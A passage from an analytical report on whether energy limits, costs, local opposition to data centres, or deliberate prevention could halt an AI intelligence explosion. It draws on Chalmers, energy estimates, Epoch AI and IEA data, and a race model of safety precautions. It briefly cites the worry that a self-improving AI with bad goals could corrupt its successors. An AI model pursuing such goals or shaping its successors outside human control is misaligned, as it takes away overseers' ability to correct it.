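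Participants disagreed about the effects of a shortage of computing power. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. In ten interviews, participants mentioned that companies have to divide their limited computing power between their own research and paying customers. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries, in which case a company would gain more by keeping its best models for itself. Companies could therefore relieve a shortage for a while by serving fewer customers.

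The interviews show which constraints researchers have in mind but don't measure how strong those constraints are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. One author sorted the answers into categories, and nobody checked the sorting independently. The interviews also took place a year before METR examined Anthropic, when participants had much less experience of AI speeding up their own work.

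Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones. If AI doesn't learn to do this, people will have to keep choosing which ideas to test, or companies will have to test more of them and use computing power on the bad ones.

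## Working out whether there is enough energy

AI runs on electricity, so an intelligence explosion could end for lack of power even if AI systems kept getting better at designing their successors. Chalmers points out that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because resources such as energy are limited. A colony of bacteria, for example, keeps doubling until it has eaten the food in its dish. He expects energy to last for many generations of AI+, though he gives no figures, and adds that these systems will probably find new ways to exploit it.

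An energy shortage can be either of two kinds of obstacle that Chalmers distinguishes, bad circumstances or a missing ability. Suppose a company has designed its next system and bought the chips, but has to wait three years for a grid connection. It has the ability to build the system, but its circumstances are delaying it. If the system instead needed more power than the Earth receives from the Sun, nobody on Earth could build it, and energy would be a structural obstacle. A claim that energy makes superintelligence impossible is therefore different from a report that the grid is short of capacity.

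### The claim that superintelligence needs too much power

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make the boldest claim of impossibility. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need with this equation:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E(brain) | Power used by one human brain | 12 watts |
| f | Energy a computer uses for each unit of energy a brain uses on the same computation | 2.7 × 10^13 |
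| G | Number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match | 8 billion, or 1 in the optimistic case |
| s | How many times it has to surpass them | 3 |

The factor of 3 comes from chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. With G at 8 billion, the estimated power requirement is about 8 × 10^24 watts, or 2 percent of the Sun's output. With G at 1, it is about 10^15 watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with present kinds of computer, although they don't think it is impossible in principle.

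The lower figure applies here because Chalmers defines AI++ by comparison with the most intelligent human, not with all of humanity combined. Nearly all of that figure comes from f.

Stiefel and Coggan derive f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in ten million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one this way would take 2.7 billion watts. The simulation would still run about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Stiefel and Coggan therefore divide 2.7 billion watts by 12 watts and multiply the result by 30,000.

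They divided incorrectly and used 900 million where the correct result is 225 million. Correcting this lowers f to about 6.8 × 10^12 and the optimistic result to about 2.4 × 10^14 watts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026), puts the world's electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, an average of about 3,300 gigawatts. One superintelligence would therefore still need 75 times as much electricity as the whole world uses.

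The bigger problem is that f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain, and an intelligent machine may not have to simulate one. Stiefel and Coggan agree that the machine need not copy the brain's structure, but say it must do the same amount of computation, just as an ox and a car must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. But their figure is for simulating a brain, which is more like the energy a car would need to simulate every muscle fibre of the ox.

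They accept that a less detailed imitation of the brain might use a thousand times less energy, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. With the division corrected, however, this saving would bring the optimistic case down to about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity. That would be an enormous amount of power, but no longer an impossible one.

The saving could be much larger. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, compares two standard models of a neuron. One tracks the electrical currents in detail and takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler one that may reproduce the right behaviour takes 13. He also points out that a computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. Simulating the person's neurons would therefore be a poor way to estimate the energy needed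 for sorting.

Current AI provides a direct test of whether AI needs as much energy as a brain simulation. Simulating a neuron in as much detail as the Blue Brain simulation, at the speed of a real brain, would take about 800 watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing hardware at the largest site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. That would be enough to simulate about 1.3 million neurons, slightly more than a honeybee has. Yet companies use data centres this size or smaller to run AI that does research tasks that would take a skilled person days.

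In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues described earlier, each AI agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model. Even if all of that had paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would have bought 30,000 kilowatt-hours. By Stiefel and Coggan's method, this is enough for about a thousandth of a second of one person's thinking, but the agents did all the engineering for a machine-learning paper on that budget.

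Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as a refutation, because they don't count success in limited domains, including writing text, as proof of intelligence equal to ours. The agents did lack good research judgment. But the conclusion would hold only if judgment took many millions of times more energy than everything these agents can already do. Nothing about the brain suggests this, since people exercise judgment with the same 12 watts.

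### What the brain shows about energy

The brain is also the best evidence that general intelligence doesn't need much power. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's consumption at about 20 watts. *But won’t we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the whole body's 100 watts and concludes that nothing fundamental prevents general intelligence from running on that much power. Learning doesn't require much energy either. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, although this leaves out what evolution contributed beforehand.

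The argument also applies to some systems more intelligent than humans. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and AI++ is supposed to be as far above us as we are above mice. If another thousandfold increase were enough for AI++, hardware as efficient as the brain could run it on 20 kilowatts. Intelligence surely depends on more than the number of neurons, but even if this estimate is a thousand times too low, the system would need only 20 megawatts, a fiftieth of what New Carlisle has.

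Sandberg says the brain's energy use proves only that systems this efficient exist. It doesn't show that engineers will match that efficiency soon, or with silicon chips. Sandberg adds that other systems might do the same mental tasks with far less energy, because evolution could only work with living cells that had to build themselves from the inside.

Sandberg was replying to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that Krauss's power figure implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of what the brain does. He warned that people can get any energy estimate they want by choosing how many operations to assume.

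The table shows that he was right. It takes several estimates that Sandberg mentions and applies them to the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the chip's speed as 1,979 trillion simple operations per second, and the chip draws up to 700 watts.

| Estimate of the brain's computation | Operations per second | Power needed on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
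| Ralph Merkle, from the brain's energy use | 10^13 to 10^16 | 4 watts to 4 kilowatts |
| Median of estimates collected by AI Impacts | 10^18 | 350 kilowatts |
| Implied by Krauss's claim | 4 × 10^20 | 140 megawatts |
| Sandberg's own figure, chosen "to be on the safe side" | 10^22 to 10^25 | 3.5 gigawatts to 3.5 terawatts |

These estimates don't all count the same kind of operation, so the comparison is rough. Still, the required power ranges from less than a light bulb uses to more than the world's electricity supply. Until somebody knows how much computation intelligence takes, such estimates cannot show that energy rules out superintelligence, and the abilities of existing AI at the power it uses now are better evidence.

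### Which explosions need much energy

Creating a machine might take a great deal of energy even if running it takes little. *Energy requirements of the singularity* (Sandberg, 2015) separates nine things that people call a singularity and finds that their energy needs have little in common.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Energy it would need |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Could rise, or fall if efficiency grows faster than use |
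| Self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, or the arrival of superintelligence | Unclear: modest if progress depends on clever insights, large if it depends on huge computations |
| A point beyond which nobody can predict the future | None in particular |
| A reorganisation of society, such as people joining into a "global brain" | Possibly a large amount, once |
| Growth that leads to faster and faster crises | Rises rapidly, and the shortages cause the crises |
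| Infinite progress | Impossible in the universe as we know it |

The energy needed for an intelligence explosion depends on how AI systems improve. If AI researchers could find better algorithms mainly by thinking, progress would take little more power than running those researchers takes. But if each new system required a much larger training run, power needs would grow with every generation.

Sandberg also argues that a system that uses more power per kilogram has to be smaller to get rid of its heat. He therefore imagines that an explosion might take place in small, dense centres that use up local resources. AI hardware is already becoming denser. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. One rack the size of a large refrigerator could then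 draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, all of which the cooling system would have to remove as heat.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. For example, a circuit that adds 3 and 4 keeps only the 7, which could also have come from 2 and 5.

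An H100 running at full speed uses 700 watts to perform 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is 120 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Each operation erases more than one bit. If we assume it erases 100, the chip uses about 1.2 million times the minimum.

According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI hardware has recently improved by 40 percent a year. At that rate, chips would reach the limit about 42 years after the H100's launch if each operation erases 100 bits, and about 55 years after it if each erases only one. Sandberg expected computers to reach the limit around 2048 because he assumed their efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years. Chips will probably stop improving well before the limit, since a transistor that switches with so little energy would make constant errors. *Thermodynamic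 Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats limits on this scale as yardsticks "far beyond current hardware".

Reversible computers, which never erase their intermediate results, could in principle use less energy than this limit. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that such machines could run fast enough to be useful. Sandberg notes that they would still have to erase bits to correct errors.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives formal ceilings on self-improvement from Landauer's limit and a data centre's power supply. It defines a singularity as ability, or its growth rate, becoming infinite by a finite date, and works out when physical limits alone would prevent one. As with a minimum generation time, ruling out infinite growth doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Under Landauer's limit, one gigawatt would allow up to 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures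 per second at room temperature. Sandberg estimates, from a simple model of neurons, that a brain loses only about 10^11 bits per second. He calls this a very weak bound on the energy that thinking requires, but the comparison gives an idea of how high the physical ceiling could be.

### What one gigawatt can do

The largest AI data centre today has roughly a gigawatt of power. If one AI worker needs a kilowatt, which is about what a high-end chip and its share of the server draw, a gigawatt supports a million AI workers. They can work all 168 hours of the week, so if they are as fast and as good as people, they do the work of 4.2 million people working 40 hours each, while the leading AI companies employ thousands.

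One kilowatt per worker is an assumption. At ten kilowatts each, the same site would support 100,000 workers, and at 100 watts each, ten million. A company would also need some of the power for experiments, and much of it goes to serving customers. But a tenth of the site's power would still support 100,000 workers at a kilowatt each, so a lack of power is unlikely to prevent an explosion from starting once AI can do the research.

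Better software then raises output without using more power. In the earlier examples, two years of progress would let the same gigawatt do the work of about 590 million of the original workers if the returns parameter r is 1.2, or 21 million if r is 0.8. Reaching the 590 million figure with more hardware alone would take 590 gigawatts, or 18 percent of the world's electricity.

The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, because both software and hardware have improved. Chips that improve by 40 percent a year would account for only a small part of this. Total energy demand has not fallen, because people use AI more and give it harder work. Reasoning, video generation and the multi-step tasks of AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. During a software intelligence explosion, a company would likewise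 use all the power it had and get more research from it.

### When an explosion needs new power plants

If better software isn't enough to sustain an intelligence explosion, AI companies will need more chips and more electricity to run them. The world produces much more electricity than data centres use.

| | Energy per year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours | 55 gigawatts |
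| All data centres, 2030 (IEA projection) | 950 terawatt-hours | 108 gigawatts |
| All electricity use in the world, 2025 | 28,600 terawatt-hours | 3,265 gigawatts |

Data centres used less than 2 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 3 percent in 2030. It also expects the world's total use to grow by 2,100 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027, more than four times what data centres used in 2025.

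Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centres. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports a projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute that AI will reach 100 gigawatts in 2030 if it keeps growing as fast as it did in 2025. The IEA projects slower growth, with all data centres, not just those used for AI, averaging 108 gigawatts that year. It thinks bottlenecks have made the faster scenarios less likely in the near term, but sees room for more growth after 2030.

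According to Gillett, America has the electricity, but the problem is getting it to where data centres need it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how new transmission lines and grid connections can take longer. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data centre demand is growing 19 percent a year while the grid is growing 2 percent.

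Many developers in the United States want to avoid the wait by burning natural gas on site. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. To be reliable, a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. Gas turbines are also scarce because orders jumped 70 percent in 2025. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030 and doubts that on-site gas will be faster on a large scale.

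Electricity is one of several limits on building data centers. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also reports shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as well as local opposition. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips require to last at least until the end of 2027, so even a company with unlimited electricity would have to wait for chips.

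So far the delays have limited how fast AI computing grows, but they haven't stopped it growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, more than twice what New Carlisle has now.

### How many generations the supply would last

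Chalmers says that energy will last for many generations of AI+. Whether he is right depends on how much more power each generation needs than the one before. Suppose the first generation uses one gigawatt, and the world's electricity supply stays at its 2025 level.

| Power needed by each generation, compared with the last | First generation to need more than all the world's electricity |
|---|---|
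| The same | Never |
| 10 percent more | The 85th after the first |
| 50 percent more | The 20th |
| Twice as much | The 12th |
| Ten times as much | The 4th |

In the example from the start of this report, AI++ arrives after 49 generations that each improve on the last by 10 percent. The world's present electricity supply would be enough for all 49 if each generation needed at most about 18 percent more power than the last. Chalmers's expectation therefore holds for an explosion driven by software, in which the need for power hardly grows. It fails if each generation needs several times the power of the last, unless AI++ takes far fewer generations to reach.

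Recent growth has been closer to the second case. Doubling computing capacity every seven months means increasing it about 3.3-fold per year. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, the power of the largest site has to grow about 2.3-fold per year to keep up. At that rate, a site that starts at one gigawatt would need all the world's electricity in less than ten years. Expansion at the present pace therefore cannot continue for long.

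A slower expansion could continue for much longer. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25 percent growth per year. If that growth continued and chips also became 40 percent more efficient each year, AI's computing power would grow tenfold in about four years and a thousandfold in about twelve. Its electricity use would grow about fifteenfold over those twelve years. Even if all data centres, not just those focused on AI, used fifteen times as much electricity as in 2025, they would need only about a quarter of the world's present electricity supply.

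Energy is therefore very unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion for good. It could eventually cap one, but both the brain and Landauer's limit suggest the cap is far above the human level. Energy is much more likely to delay an explosion, and the length of the delay depends on how much extra computing the explosion needs. If better software is enough, power causes almost no delay. If AI++ takes a thousand times today's computing power, the wait is about twelve years at the pace just described, still within the decades that Chalmers's argument allows. The wait would be longer if chip efficiency stalled, or if people decided that so much electricity was not worth paying for.

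## Judging whether people will pay for the energy

Even when the grid has plenty of power, a data centre can go without it if nobody will pay for the electricity and the buildings, the community won't accept them, or officials won't grant permits.

Chalmers mentions energy and money only as circumstances that could stop an explosion. Counting some energy limits as motivational defeaters therefore extends his scheme, though it fits his definitions because he already classes prevention by legal or financial means as motivational. But he had in mind people who don't want AI to become more intelligent. A farmer who votes against a data centre because she is worried about her well may not object to superintelligence, yet her vote could still help prevent it from getting the power it needs.

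Analysts of the data centre business also distinguish local consent from power supply. Vincent (2026), reporting the property company CBRE's research in *CBRE*, lists local approvals, power and fibre connections among the things developers have to secure.

### A test for shortages and refusals

An energy limit is a motivational obstacle if the project would go ahead with the same physical supply but more willingness from everyone involved. Otherwise, it is a situational obstacle.

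Suppose a company wants a gigawatt in a region whose power stations and lines have no spare capacity. The obstacle is situational, because the site would have no electricity even if every resident, official and investor welcomed it. Given five or ten years, however, willing people could build new lines and power stations. If the shortage lasts that long because nobody would approve or pay for them, the cause is unwillingness.

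Suppose the grid has a spare gigawatt, but the town votes against the data centre. The company would build it if more voters supported it, so the obstacle is a lack of motivation.

The obstacle is harder to classify when power is available and the town agrees, but investors withdraw because they expect poor financial returns. More willing investors would get the data centre built, so by the test the obstacle to building it is motivational. Whether lack of motivation is also the obstacle to an intelligence explosion depends on why investors expect poor returns. They might expect competitors to copy each new model and undercut its price. The next system could then be much better and still lose money, and only investors' unwillingness to fund it would prevent it from being built. But if investors expect a larger model to be hardly any better, and they are right, funding the data centre would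 not lead to an explosion, because the underlying obstacle would be diminishing returns.

Some real cases are hard to classify without more information. In the summer of 2026, Texas halted new grid connections for data centres pending an audit involving ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The halt is a response to a shortage if the grid has no room, but if it has room and the halt continues, the state is refusing power it could supply.

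### What a gigawatt costs

A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $526 million.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical site of this size in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year, including chips, networking, buildings, land, staff, taxes and the return the company must earn on its investment. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would be about 6 percent of the total. Epoch AI itself assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads, which gives an annual electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7 percent.

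*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites a higher electricity cost from the broker Bernstein, which assumed a price of 15 cents, but even that is modest compared with the cost of building and equipping the site.

| | Cost per year for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, running constantly | $0.53 billion |
| Electricity on Epoch AI's assumptions | $0.59 billion |
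| Electricity at Bernstein's price of $150 per megawatt-hour | $1.3 billion |
| Everything, if chips last seven years | $7 billion |
| Everything, Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5 billion |
| Everything, if chips last three years | $13 billion |

On Epoch AI's assumptions, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only 7 percent. The price would have to rise about fifteenfold to double the total. How long the chips last matters far more. The difference in cost between chips that last three years and chips that last seven is about ten times the whole electricity bill. Comparisons between countries also suggest that electricity prices matter less than other costs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that American companies can build much more cost-efficient data centres, even though commentators often credit China with cheaper electricity.

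If a company has finished the building and installed the chips but is still waiting for permission to switch them on, it bears nearly all of its other costs of $7.9 billion a year, or about $660 million a month. One month of waiting then costs more than a year's electricity, so it would make sense for the company to pay several times the normal price for power it could have immediately.

So the price of electricity is unlikely to hold back a company that expects its AI to earn even close to what its chips cost. Trouble getting permission or financing is more likely to hold it back.

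### Whether investors will keep paying

America's largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their combined operating cash flow, the cash from their ordinary business, in the third quarter. Past that point, the group as a whole has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Its plans then depend more on how much investors and lenders think AI will earn, because falling share prices make selling shares a more expensive way to raise money, and lenders charge more when they doubt that a borrower will repay.

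In the projection Gillett reported, AI could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that running that much would cost about $850 billion a year, including about $60 billion for electricity. For investors to get the return they require, AI would have to earn the full $850 billion plus whatever companies spend on research staff.

Rapid progress could make investors more or less willing to pay. If new chips came so quickly that companies had to replace old ones after three years, the same 100 gigawatts would cost $1.3 trillion a year. But more capable AI might also earn much more. An investor who fears the higher cost and doubts the higher earnings won't invest, even if an intelligence explosion is technically possible.

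But a loss of confidence wouldn't shut down existing data centres. Their owners have already paid for the chips, and running them costs little by comparison, so even a bankrupt company's site would probably keep running under a new owner. A financing slump would therefore hold computing power near its existing level for a while. That would seriously hinder an explosion that needs ever more chips, but it would matter less to a software intelligence explosion, as long as someone still paid for the research.

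### How far the opposition has spread

Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counts the projects that this opposition has blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) gives its total for 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) covers the second. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports the company Relae's count of cancellations, and Heatmap has its own count.

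| Period | Source | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Fortune | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | McLaren | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
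| July to September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

The totals for the third quarter differ by a factor of two, and Heatmap thinks even its own is probably too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Both sources report rising cancellations. Relae counted seven in the same quarter of 2025. Of the 16 in 2026, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

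State governments have become less welcoming too. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 32 percent of the data centre bills he reviewed in 2025 dealt with incentives for developers, compared with 11 percent of the next batch he reviewed. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centres that need more than 20 megawatts, a fiftieth of what a 1 GW site needs, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. In July Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, describe the industry's fear that other states would follow. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year, and by August legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills.

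In the November midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several Ohio towns banned sites above 25 megawatts, and others banned data centres outright. A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

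These votes are good evidence of what people in those places want, but the places are not typical. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a data centre is already controversial, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Polls suggest that opposition is much more widespread. McGuireWoods cites surveys in which 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own communities. They might accept one somewhere else, so stronger evidence of general opposition comes from a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

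The congressional and state elections are harder to interpret. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centres swept their races, but they may have won for other reasons. In September, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) had found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

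### What the opponents object to

Electricity bills are an important part of the dispute. A company for which electricity is 7 percent of costs can easily outbid a household for it. *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (Barrett, 2026) describes power bills as a ballot issue in the midterms. In February, *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) noted that many people blamed data centres for rising prices.

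Data centres may raise household electricity bills in some places but not in others. If a utility builds new lines and power stations for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay more. If the data centre pays for its own connection and contributes to the upkeep of the existing grid, households could pay less. Some technology companies argue that data centres stabilise or lower prices, but residents often expect prices to rise. Fortune (2026) quotes one resident who said that the cost of new infrastructure would fall on the utility's customers and "doesn't go to the developer".

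Yet residents complain most often about water, not energy. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*, using Heatmap's data, reports that residents raised water use in over 40 percent of the disputes Heatmap reviewed, followed by energy use, electricity prices and noise. In many places, then, people are refusing the site, so the power goes unused, and cheaper or cleaner electricity would not change their minds.

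### Ways around a refusal

Companies can build their own power plants. Epoch AI expects this to raise the cost of a site, but even if the power cost twice as much as grid power, the total cost would rise by only about 7 percent. A company with its own plant competes less with households for electricity, which addresses one of the main objections to data centers. The plant doesn't resolve concerns about water, though, and a gas plant adds to the noise and air pollution that TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* lists among residents' complaints.

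Burning gas could also conflict with a company's promises to cut its emissions. If a company gave up a site for this reason, the obstacle would be motivational, because gas was available and the company chose not to burn it. The IEA found many American developers planning gas plants on site, which suggests that such promises do not currently deter companies much.

A company can also build somewhere else. Vincent reports that Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia, long the centre of the industry, in data centre construction. But moving gets harder as opposition spreads. Texas had no cancellations from local opposition in 2025, according to Gizmodo, but the state then halted grid connections. Some towns now act before anyone proposes a project there. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring Minnesota town. Harpersville, Alabama,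 did much the same after developers approached its neighbours. Companies could still build abroad, where American voters have no say, if a foreign government will accept them and they can get the chips there.

Companies could also share the benefits with local residents. S&P Global reported in January that many projects were still advancing on promises of jobs and tax revenue. Judging by the cost figures, companies could offer a lot more. One percent of the yearly cost of a 1 GW site is $85 million, which would give every household in a county of 10,000 households $8,500 a year. Many people who object to higher bills might accept that, but those who fear that their wells will run dry might not, and residents who distrust the developer may not believe the offer.

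Some developers go ahead despite local opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks. According to TechRadar, AI companies have also begun to sue over local restrictions and have won some early victories.

### Stopped, moved or delayed

According to Heatmap, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, up from about 40 percent in its earlier review. Projects seem to have shifted from delay to cancellation during the year, since in February the research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations and described most of the affected projects as delayed.

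Moratoria are usually much shorter. New York's and Superior's run for a year, Harpersville's for six months, and the one in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, for 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, is unusual in banning construction until 2031. Governments can extend a moratorium or replace it with permanent rules. In December, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a law with strict regulations was on its way to New York's governor.

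Cancelled projects are a poor measure of lost computing power, because developers propose far more than they build. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, expects companies to complete only about 10 percent of the projects now underway. Some of the $260 billion in projects that Heatmap counts as cancelled in 2026 would never have been built anyway, and some of the rest will move to other sites. CBRE found record construction in the first half of the year. Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main American markets was vacant, so customers were taking nearly everything that developers finished. So far, refusals seem to have moved and delayed AI computing much more than they have prevented it.

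A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats have urged, would be a much bigger obstacle, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. But computing power could keep growing even if the whole world refused to give AI more electricity than it uses today. If companies kept replacing their chips, and the energy efficiency of new chips improved by 40 percent a year, computing power would grow a thousandfold in about 20 years, compared with about 12 if the electricity supply also grew.

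That calculation assumes that companies can still afford the new chips. If investors also refused to fund them, computing power would hardly grow. A lasting loss of investor confidence could therefore delay an explosion longer than voters' opposition to data centres could.

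## Judging whether people will stop AI development

People could also decide against more intelligent AI, whatever its electricity costs. Chalmers distinguishes disinclination, where those who could build the next system don't want to, from active prevention, where they want to but somebody stops them with laws, money or military force.

A lack of motivation would end AI development only if every capable developer shared it, since a single willing one could carry on. Outside prevention could also stop development, even if every developer were eager to continue, but someone would need power over all of them and would have to keep using it.

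Chalmers thought active prevention "entirely possible" but doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. In a footnote, he recalls discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, whether the armed forces or another branch of government might try to prevent human-level AI because it could lead to an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. On this reasoning, the US government would worry far more about Chinese AI+ than about American AI+. Chalmers thought an arms race might begin once governments understood the possible consequences.

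This was one informal discussion among people whose job is to think about foreign rivals. But the difficulty it raised is real, and companies face it too. Developers have good reasons not to let AI build its own successors. Ord points out that doing so would probably speed up AI's abilities more than it would speed up safety research, and that a single AI with bad goals could corrupt every later one. Larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from moderately dangerous systems. Even a developer who accepts all of this may expect a rival to go ahead.

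### How a race wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

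A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

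s = µ/(en)

If this value is more than 1, every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise the teams settle at this level, and none can do better by changing only its own choice.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set to 1. At this value, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as the most capable possible team gains from its skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
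|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |

These are not forecasts, because nobody knows the right value of µ. If µ were 5, even five bitter rivals who knew nothing of each other's capabilities would take complete precautions, since recklessness would gain them too little. The table does show how a race can produce a result nobody wants. In the worst case for uninformed teams, with five teams and an enmity of 1, each team would be five times better off if all took complete precautions, but none does because it would lose by being careful alone.

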